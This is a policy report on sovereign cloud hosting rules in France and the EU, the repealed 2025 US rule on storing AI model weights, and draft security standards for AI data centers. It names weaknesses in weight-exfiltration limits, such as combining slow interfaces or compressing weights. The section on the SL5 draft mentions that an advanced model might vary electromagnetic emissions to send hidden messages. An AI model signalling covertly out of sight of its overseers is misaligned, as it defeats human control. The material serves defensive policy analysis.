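France's best-known dispute over sovereign hosting concerns the Health Data Hub. The platform chose Scaleway as its host when the company had the HDS certificate but was still seeking SecNumCloud qualification, the sovereignty label, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. The platform had judged candidates on over 350 technical criteria, including security, speed, and the ability to cope with failures and heavy use. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* concluded that these criteria seemed to have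 counted for more than already being qualified.

### The unfinished EU rules

The EU has four measures that overlap with the French ones. Only the second was in use in December 2026.

- **The cloud certification scheme (EUCS)** would replace national cybersecurity certificates with a single European one. An early draft included ownership rules like SecNumCloud's at the top level, but governments disagreed about them and a 2024 draft dropped them. In June 2026 the Commission wrote that the EU had not yet adopted the scheme and that work on it would resume. Certification would be voluntary unless another law required it. An AI company that sought it would have to secure its cloud service, whichever model it ran.
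- **The Cloud Sovereignty Framework** is a scoring method that the Commission published in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases. It rates bids against eight objectives, one of which covers EU control over data and AI. In April 2026 the Commission awarded a €180 million cloud contract to European companies including Scaleway and OVHcloud. An AI host needs a good score only if it wants the Commission's business.
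- **The revised Cybersecurity Act** deals with risks from suppliers of hardware and software. It was still a proposal in June 2026. It could restrict whose equipment an AI data center uses.
- **The Cloud and AI Development Act** would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet sovereignty criteria. The Commission proposed it on June 3, 2026.

Balocco's *Cloud sovrano, la nuova strategia Ue* (2026) describes this as a change of strategy in which EUCS alone is no longer enough. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that cybersecurity certification suits technical criteria but not wider concerns about sovereignty. The Commission therefore moved the ownership question into a separate law.

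Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a text for that law, and its rules would apply only a year after it took effect. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament presented their report on the proposal on November 11. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress.

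### Assurance levels for AI services

The proposed act would cover AI directly. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the act's definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely. A chat assistant hosted this way for a labor ministry would therefore be covered.

Governments would first assess which of their activities help preserve public order, for example in policing, defense, justice or energy. For those activities, they could buy only services at assurance levels 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would need level 1. The main criteria come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

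| Level | Who assesses the service | May a non-EU company control the provider? | Staff | Cybersecurity certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Yes, with a guarantee about its home country's rules on reporting software flaws | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | None named |
| 2 | Independent auditor | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access and disruption | In the EU | "Substantial" |
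| 3 | Independent auditor | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | EU citizens | "Substantial" |
| 4 | Independent auditor | No | EU citizens | "High" |

Until EUCS exists, a national certificate such as SecNumCloud would go in the last column. At every level the provider must have a legal establishment in the EU and keep its equipment there, though at level 1 the customer may agree otherwise.

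An American AI company could probably reach level 1 by setting up a European subsidiary with European servers. Level 2 would be much harder because the company would have to show that it had prevented its home government from obtaining customers' data, the guarantee that Carniaux could not give. It would probably need a technical barrier, since a promise to contest demands does not prevent access.

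Level 3 would be open to American companies only if the Commission approved the United States. One condition for approval is that the country cannot force a provider to cut off service or to enforce its sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. US sanctions law appears to conflict with this condition.

A European company could instead run an American model on its own servers, but if the model is closed-weight, the developer would have to give the company a copy of the weights. A rule that protects a government's data from foreign control would then make the model easier to steal, because more people in more places would have access to the weights.

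Even that might not be enough at level 4, which bars foreign companies from controlling the software's development. The proposal does not specify whether a model's weights count as software. New York's licensing bill raises the same problem because it refers to source code. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American chips.

The criteria that mention AI are about customers' data. From level 2 upward, nobody may use data from the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. To check compliance, auditors could request contracts, data-flow diagrams, and documents naming the model, its version and its training sources. They might therefore learn which model was running, something cloud providers often don't know about their customers. But they would use that information to trace data, and no criterion concerns what the model can do.

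The annexes define customer data as what a customer puts into a service or produces by using it. The provider's original weights would not fall under this definition, so they could leave the EU. If a ministry fine-tuned a model on its own files, the new weights would probably be customer data and would have to stay in the EU unless the ministry decided otherwise.

Providers would choose and pay their auditors, as in FedRAMP. An auditor could not accept a fee that depended on the result, and could not have audited the same provider under the act in the previous ten years or sold it related services in the past year. These limits are tighter than those that failed in Gujarat, but they leave out the central fund and random assignment that Duflo and colleagues tested there. A national authority would then review the audit, and authorities in other member states would have 60 days to object, which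 might discourage a government from approving its own country's providers without proper scrutiny.

National authorities could inspect premises and fine providers that broke the rules, and customers could claim compensation. Public buyers could use an unrecognized service if no suitable recognized one was available, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Some US agencies skipped FedRAMP for similar reasons, so these exceptions could matter a lot in practice.

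### The dispute over sovereignty criteria

The Commission bases its case on Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. A foreign government could order a provider to disclose data or stop serving a public body, and encryption would not prevent the loss of service.

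Connect Europe (2026), which represents large European telecoms companies, supports common criteria but wants them to be proportionate. Many of its members sell cloud services and would gain from the act.

American technology companies would lose from the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act. Their trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, considers the act discriminatory and expects it to split the market. The association set out these objections in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) on the day the Commission published the proposal.

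An owner's nationality is also a poor guide to how well a company fixes its servers. Excluding the largest providers might leave an agency with a service that is safer from US warrants but easier to hack. The 2023 break-in at Microsoft shows that size doesn't guarantee security either, and there is little public evidence comparing break-ins at the two kinds of provider. How to weigh the two risks depends on the data. Ordinary criminals are a bigger worry for a town library than a foreign order to cut off its service, which a defense ministry has good reason to fear.

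Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it would probably preserve the status quo. They say it presents reliance on foreign providers as a sovereignty issue but then treats it as an information security issue. They also object to the public-order test, which decides who must go beyond level 1. An agency the test doesn't cover could comply by staying with its American provider's European subsidiary.

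Under the proposal, private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking could assess their own cloud use voluntarily, and the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*, Connect Europe welcomed the general direction of Parliament's draft report but warned against extending mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty framework will be one of the main disputes in the final negotiations.

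### The same model on other data

Under all these rules, whether a model needs certified hosting depends on the data or the customer. Suppose the startup that serves the Lyon hospital builds its product on a general model that is also very good at virology. It must run the model with a certified host when it stores the hospital's records, but it can run an identical copy in an uncertified data center for an advertising agency or for a stranger who asks about viruses. If a French ministry used the model on sensitive files, SecNumCloud could apply to the ministry's copy but not to the others.

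The rules concern cloud services, so they don't cover everything the ministry might do with the model. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that organizations can run small language models on ordinary computers and large ones on their own powerful servers. A ministry that ran the model on its own machines would have no cloud provider to certify.

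## The 2025 US rule on where AI model weights could be stored

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued a rule limiting where companies could keep the weights of the most advanced AI models outside the United States. Some foreign data centers would have had to meet a security standard and pass a yearly assessment to hold them. The rule depended on the model itself, whereas the French and EU rules depend on whose data a model processes. That makes it the closest legal text so far to a hosting requirement for dangerously capable AI. The government never enforced it and formally repealed it on November 19, 2026.

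The rule, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of its provisions dealt with AI chips, but sending a file to another country can also count as an export, so the bureau could require a license for moving weights abroad. Keeping weights in the United States is not an export, so a developer could have stored them there with whatever security it chose.

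### Which weights the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the US list of export-controlled items, under a new code, ECCN 4E091.

The rule included a method for counting operations, illustrated with a very simple model. Each weight takes part in two operations when a piece of training data passes through the model and four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

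Developers also had to count some of the computation behind artificial training data. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. A small model distilled from a very large closed one could therefore be covered. But a developer who imitated a competitor's model might not know how many operations to add, because companies often keep that number secret.

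The rule also covered foreign models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. A French company that used American chips would have needed US permission to send its own weights to some countries.

The bureau chose computation as its measure because performance generally rises with it and because developers decide on a computing budget before they start training. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It decided against a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

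The rule exempted published weights, however capable the model. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would have needed no license, because anyone who wanted such abilities could download them and had no reason to steal a weaker model.

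This would have kept the rule from controlling models that no longer gave anyone an advantage. It would also have made the rule cover less whenever open models improved. If an open model had caught up with the best closed ones, the rule might have covered almost nothing, even if all of these models were dangerous.

A developer could also modify an open model and keep the new weights secret without losing the exemption, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 instead, although this number determined whether some companies needed a license.

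### Where the weights could go

Exporting covered weights to any country generally required a license. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a license anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, as long as they stored the weights in a facility that met the security standard.

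Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model matches it.

| What the company wants to do | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Store the weights in Ohio | Nothing |
| Store them in its own data center in Brazil | A facility that met the security standard |
| Give a copy to a Brazilian company | A license, which the bureau would normally refuse |
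| Answer Brazilian users' questions over the internet | Nothing new |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Nothing |

The rule was less clear about whether the security standard applied to a data center in an allied country such as Britain. The exception's wording applied it there, but the introduction described the standard as a safeguard for places where theft or diversion was more likely.

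Cloud providers inside the United States were also supposed to ask some customers whether they planned to send model weights abroad. This applied, for example, when an American subsidiary of an Indian company rented chips to train a covered model. A provider that did not ask could be accused of helping to break the law. This role resembles the one that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, but it covered only training and only some customers.

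### What the data center had to do

The security standard was in an annex, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, available on CustomsMobile. It included the requirements for FedRAMP High, the program's top level, and nine more controls from the NIST catalog. One of the added controls requires tests in which people try to get past the building's physical defenses.

An accredited 3PAO had to certify each year that the data center complied, and the bureau could see the result. FedRAMP itself did not have to approve the data center. Only firms that had already assessed a FedRAMP High cloud service could certify compliance. The data center would presumably have chosen and paid its assessor, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP.

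The supplement classified model weights and proprietary training techniques as highly sensitive, whereas FedRAMP bases its classification on the agency's data. Under the supplement, an assessor would therefore have had to check how well the facility protected the model, even if its customers used it only to proofread public web pages.

The physical requirements included server areas without windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had a perimeter alarm system and could respond within 15 minutes. The data center also needed ways to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

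Weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used. Cloud customers often share machines, and a flaw in the software that keeps their data separate could expose one customer's files to another. The data center also had to log how people used its systems, including requests to a model and fine-tuning jobs.

The data center needed a vetting plan that covered everyone with access to the building or its systems, which would presumably have included remote engineers like those in China who helped maintain Microsoft's government clouds. It also had to check anyone allowed on site without an escort against sanctions lists, and exclude them if they had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country under an arms embargo. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company needed extra checks but could still be hired. The data center also needed a program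 for detecting employees who might steal or misuse what they had access to.

### The six-month test

The supplement also limited how fast data could leave. A slower connection gives staff more time to notice someone stealing the weights. For every interface that led to the weights, directly or indirectly, the data center had to work out the output rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose, then monitor the output and cap it at that rate. Further restrictions applied if someone could extract the weights at the capped rate in six months or less.

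Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the dividing line is

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second,

or 63 kilobytes a second. An administrator's connection of one gigabit a second is about 2,000 times as fast and could carry the whole file in a little over two hours.

A chat service with enough users can also exceed 63 kilobytes a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second sends each user roughly 200 bytes of text a second, so about 320 people receiving answers at once would reach the limit. With 100,000 people, the service would send out 20 megabytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in 14 hours.

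The rule allowed such a service, but an interface this fast could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API (application programming interface, a fixed set of requests that outside software can send). The supplement gave inference and fine-tuning as examples. The company had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model. A busy chat service could therefore continue, but an administrator's general-purpose connection would have had to become slower or much more restricted.

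This makes sense because normal answers do not contain the weights. To steal a terabyte in 14 hours, an intruder would have to replace every answer with pieces of the file, and users would notice. Hiding small pieces in a few answers would take much longer. The calculation therefore shows only how much data an interface could carry, and the assessor would still have had to judge whether anyone could get weights into that traffic.

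The test had other weaknesses. It applied to each interface separately, so two interfaces each running at 60 kilobytes a second would pass, but a thief who used both could copy the weights in about three months. A thief might also compress the weights first and accept a somewhat worse model. The rule also didn't explain how an assessor should decide how fast an interface legitimately needed to be. The company would have had a reason to choose a generous figure, since its customers would complain if the service slowed down.

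### What the rule left free

The supplement ended with an exemption for anyone who intentionally published weights, data or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. The bureau also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

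The exemption fits awkwardly with the case for controlling closed models. The bureau wanted to refuse most license applications because a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist group that got an advanced model's weights, for example, could use the model's full abilities indefinitely. Yet a company that could not get a license to share its weights with one Brazilian firm could have legally published them for everyone, including terrorists. Commercial interest would usually prevent this, since publishing a valuable model gives away what the company sells, but the rule added no other safeguard.

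The rule also left access over the internet unrestricted. The bureau wanted people around the world to benefit from American models and thought controlling where the weights were stored would make this safer. It also accepted that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the stated aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem" that kept advanced AI away from foreign adversaries.

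A developer that offers a model through an API can still close accounts and screen requests, but the storage exception required the data center only to keep records and secure the system. The impostor with the invented biotech firm could have queried a virology model while in almost any country, and the data center would still have kept its certificate.

Foreign customers could also rent chips in approved data centers to run their own models. According to the supplement, this would change only if the United States imposed the same restriction on domestic data centers.

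Finally, approved data centers could fine-tune a covered model as long as the extra training took no more than 25% of the original operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that allows 5 × 10^25, five times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes a model belongs in its most capable category. The limit might have stopped a company from building what was effectively a new frontier model in an unapproved country, but it would not have kept the original model's safeguards in place, because removing a model's learned refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of the allowed operations.

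### Validated end users and chip quotas

Companies that wanted large numbers of chips had to comply with more of the supplement than companies that only wanted to store weights. A validated end user is a company that the bureau has approved in advance, so suppliers do not need a license for every shipment. The bureau opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule then divided it in two. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied places could apply for "universal" status, which allowed them to build in most of the world with one approval. Other companies could apply for "national" status, one country at a time.

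Validated companies had to follow the whole supplement, including its rules on use. They were responsible for ensuring that nobody used their chips or other controlled items for prohibited weapons work, for the armed forces of arms-embargoed countries, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. A company that used the storage exception alone had to meet only the three parts of the supplement on basic security, AI security and staff. General export law still prohibited some dangerous uses, but the storage certificate did not depend on how customers behaved.

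The rule measured chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The official formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits).

Manufacturers usually count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so a chip's TPP can be calculated by multiplying the speed on its data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length. The common server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. This figure can be used to convert the rule's quotas into a number of H100s.

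| Who the quota applied to | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A "national" company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Ordinary licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 combined | 790 million | 50,000 |

The bureau set the company quotas about a year behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. A government that promised to protect the chips could get its country's quota doubled. "Universal" companies had no fixed quota but could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied places, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. American universal companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

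### Objections and repeal

The quotas seem to have drawn much more opposition than the storage standard. The list of allies left out Switzerland, Israel and 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment of its members, and Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. These critics had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and the excluded countries wanted to buy them. But their objections had some merit, because a country that could not get enough American chips might turn to Chinese suppliers, leaving the United States with less influence over its data centers.

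Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The official in charge told staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

The bureau issued guidance at the same time on chip diversion, in which chips sold to an approved buyer end up with a prohibited one, for instance when a Chinese company buys them through a subsidiary in another country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau told suppliers to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, since these could have enough computing power to train AI models for countries of concern.

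The formal repeal took another 18 months. CustomsMobile, which republishes trade regulations, still listed the supplement as current in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, because some parts repeated older guidance.

The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 and several of the license exceptions. It kept one exception for chip manufacturing, and it continued to apply US controls worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

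The repeal's effect on the validated end user program is less clear. The program for data centers is three months older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it could survive in its original form, without the "universal" and "national" versions or the quotas. The new rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the program, but its official summary does not mention validated end users. Either way, the supplement's limits on storing model weights no longer apply to any models, because ECCN 4E091 is gone.

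### Lessons from an unenforced rule

The bureau gave up on enforcement eight months before the security standard was due to take effect on January 15, 2026, so no data center ever had to pass the assessment. As a result, the rule provides no evidence about how much compliance costs, how many facilities would have qualified or whether the standard would have prevented theft.

The rule shows that a government can build a hosting requirement mostly from existing parts. The bureau used a common compute threshold, an existing catalog of security controls, and assessors that FedRAMP had already accredited. It had to invent only a few requirements specific to weights, such as the six-month test.

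Borrowing from FedRAMP had drawbacks. The supplement still referred to FedRAMP High and 3PAOs after FedRAMP dropped both names in 2026. If the standard had been in force, the bureau would have had to decide whether the new Class D was equivalent to High. FedRAMP's assessors also had no particular experience with output limits for model weights.

The bureau relied on FedRAMP's assessors but not its reviewers, who had noticed the gaps in Microsoft's account of GCC High. Under the storage exception, an assessor's certificate was enough without a FedRAMP review. Skipping that review would have saved time but also made the rule more dependent on assessors whom the data centers paid.

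The repeal is weak evidence about whether a rule on weights alone could survive politically, because the protests were mainly about chips and about which countries counted as close allies. A narrower rule would have affected only the few companies with models above the threshold, though these are among the best able to lobby against it.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

The replacement restricts chips according to whom a data center serves. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in another country. The bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

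The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The bureau will decide applications case by case. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.)

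A "significant" amount is anything above 12 million TPP. Using the official formula, that is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

This is very few chips for frontier AI. Based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of an H100's performance, 760 H100s would need more than 19 years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore applies to much smaller projects, including companies that only want to run models. The AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted inference on rented chips.

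Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, which is below the threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance). If the customer later wants 300 more, the total passes the threshold and the operator needs a license, even though the chips are already in the building. Morrison Foerster explains that the operator can't avoid this by putting the extra 300 in a second data center if the two are linked and share work. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

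The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The operator may struggle to tell whether a customer uses its chips for this or for something else. Checking who the customer is may be easier, but a Chinese company could hide its ownership through a chain of subsidiaries. The rule therefore requires data centers and chip suppliers to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership.

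To reduce diversion, the rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Chips sent there for American companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists sets a security standard for stored weights. An American developer can now keep its most advanced model in a Brazilian data center without the guards, dedicated devices or output limits that the supplement would have required. The bureau is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027. The law firm expects industry's main issues to include the 12 million threshold and the treatment of linked data centers.

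## Draft security standards for AI data centers

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule left the United States with no official security standard for stored model weights. A regulator that wanted to certify data centers for the virology model would need a new one. It could start from FedRAMP's list of controls, but a frontier model's weights are harder to protect than an agency's files. Copies sit in the memory of many chips and in the backups saved during training. The thief might be a hacker, an employee, a chip supplier or a foreign intelligence agency.

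Research groups and NIST, the US standards institute, published several drafts and analyses in 2026. None is binding yet, and each covers only part of what certifiers would have to test for dangerous models.

### RAND's five security levels

The security a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, therefore defines five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should stop.

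| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency in its routine operations |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency when the model is its top priority |

SL3 might be enough if the regulator mainly fears that criminals will steal the virology model and sell it to terrorists, but the regulator needs SL4 or SL5 if it fears theft by a government with a secret weapons program.

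The top level, SL5, is very hard to test. It is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of anything published, and no assessor can stage an attack like that. An SL5 certificate could show only that a data center has the measures experts think would stop such an attack, so its value would depend on whether the experts chose the right measures.

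### Gaps in the existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares what a frontier training site needs with widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 (the catalog behind FedRAMP) and ISO 27001 (the basis of France's health data certificate). The think tank found that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training. It considered only sites that one company owns and uses entirely for training.

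One gap in ordinary security standards concerns checkpoints. A training run can last for weeks, and chips often fail, so the software regularly saves the weights to avoid starting again. Each save, or checkpoint, is a portable copy of the unfinished model. An assessor following an ordinary standard might treat it as just another backup file, even though a thief who took a late checkpoint would have most of what the company had paid for.

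Ordinary security also focuses on traffic entering and leaving the building, but during training most traffic runs between chips inside it, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools. Staff who notice something suspicious may hesitate to stop the run, because every idle hour wastes expensive computing time.

The small processors that let administrators restart or repair servers remotely are another weak point. They work below the operating system, so an intruder who controls one may keep access even after the server's software is completely reinstalled. If the intruder reaches the network that links these processors, the damage can spread across the whole cluster.

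The foundation recommends keeping SP 800-53's strictest set of controls and adding an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI data centers.

NIST has begun similar work. Its draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. Guo and Tomlinson too found that AI data centers lacked established standards. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for new ones.

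The draft lists several threats that matter when a developer rents space in a data center. A chip's memory may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts work. The customer, the model's owner and the data center operator also need protection from one another. For example, the operator might copy the weights, and a customer might run malicious software that attacks the building's systems. The draft recommends checking every request as if an intruder might have sent it, using hardware that keeps data encrypted during computation, and requiring a person to approve each model before it goes into service.

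The draft isn't yet enough to base a certificate on. Its recommendations are general, and a company could reasonably disagree with its assessor about whether it had followed them. Guo and Tomlinson also leave the building, staff, power and cooling systems, and supplier management to separate NIST work. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026.

### The SL5 draft

The most detailed draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose participants include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in 10 families, almost all adapted from SP 800-53. This first version, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Later versions will add the rest. The task force wants AI companies to be able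 to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is contained in a single building and may run only tested and digitally signed software. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the network.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Unlike the six-month test in the expired US rule, this cap appears to apply to the enclave's whole boundary, so a thief could not get around it by combining several slow connections.

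The draft leaves the size of the cap to each company. Suppose a company wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years, or about 316 million seconds. The cap would then be

10^12 bytes ÷ 316 million seconds ≈ 3,200 bytes a second.

At 200 bytes a second per user, about 16 people could receive answers at the same time. The company could serve more people by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave.

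Such a low limit matters less for the use Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind, where a company's best model does AI research for the company itself. But it rules out a large public service, as does the ban on outside connections, which would prevent the vaccine researcher from reaching the virology model from her office. A hosting requirement at this level would come close to banning online access to the model.

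**Facilities.** The building rules come from US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where people handle classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can follow them in, and they may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a spy could use to extract secrets. Racks that process the weights need additional shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might vary these signals to send hidden messages.

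AI chips would have to protect the model even from the server that contains them. Each chip would control which parts of its memory the server could read, encrypt whatever it sent to other chips, and refuse to run unsigned code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet these requirements, because some of their protections depend on a trusted execution environment, an isolated and encrypted part of the server's main processor. Nvidia's designers also did not plan for physical attacks. A manufacturer needs years to add such features, so buyers have to ask for them before the design is final.

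**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the top level. The company investigates employees' backgrounds and repeats the check every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Private companies cannot investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely they monitor staff. The draft requires companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but no existing method reliably detects such content when a sophisticated attacker has made it. They are also unsure whether any long-distance network link can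 withstand attacks by a determined state.

A bigger problem for a regulator is that the company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve the facility, whereas FedRAMP and the expired US rule at least required an assessment by an outside firm. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A government that adopted the standard would have to find its own assessors.

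### RAND's secure inference data center

Designers of a data center that only runs finished models can leave out much of the software that an intruder might exploit, because its staff do not need to change the weights or try out new training code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities of this kind at SL5.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. An ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways, so an intruder who gets in can usually use it to send files out. They can't send files out over a link that only carries questions into the protected area. The answers presumably leave through a separate outgoing link, where engineers can limit the bandwidth and monitor the traffic closely.

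RAND also calls for formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component behaves as its designers specified. These proofs are much easier for a small component with one task than for a general-purpose operating system, so RAND keeps features to a minimum.

In return, operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These limits would be difficult for a company that updates its model every few weeks or whose customers expect the model to search the web. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit its general use.

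RAND says such a facility can be built now with proven technology, while the SL5 draft depends partly on chip features that current products lack. RAND's narrower task probably explains much of the difference. But RAND advises starting with detailed design and prototypes, so practical problems may still appear.

### How secure the leading developers are

In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that no AI company had publicly stated its RAND level by May 2025. The closest the companies have come may be their work on the SL5 draft, which lists security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors. Companies that had already reached SL5 would have little reason to help plan for reaching it in 2028 or 2029. But the draft doesn't rate any company, and its contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

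Outside estimates are more specific. In 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and some were far behind. This was a personal judgment and is now more than a year old. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded the same year that neither AI companies nor existing data centers could keep state-level attackers from stealing weights.

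Evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says the lower levels closely resemble industry best practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That is roughly consistent with Thiergart's estimate, but it is not really a measurement.

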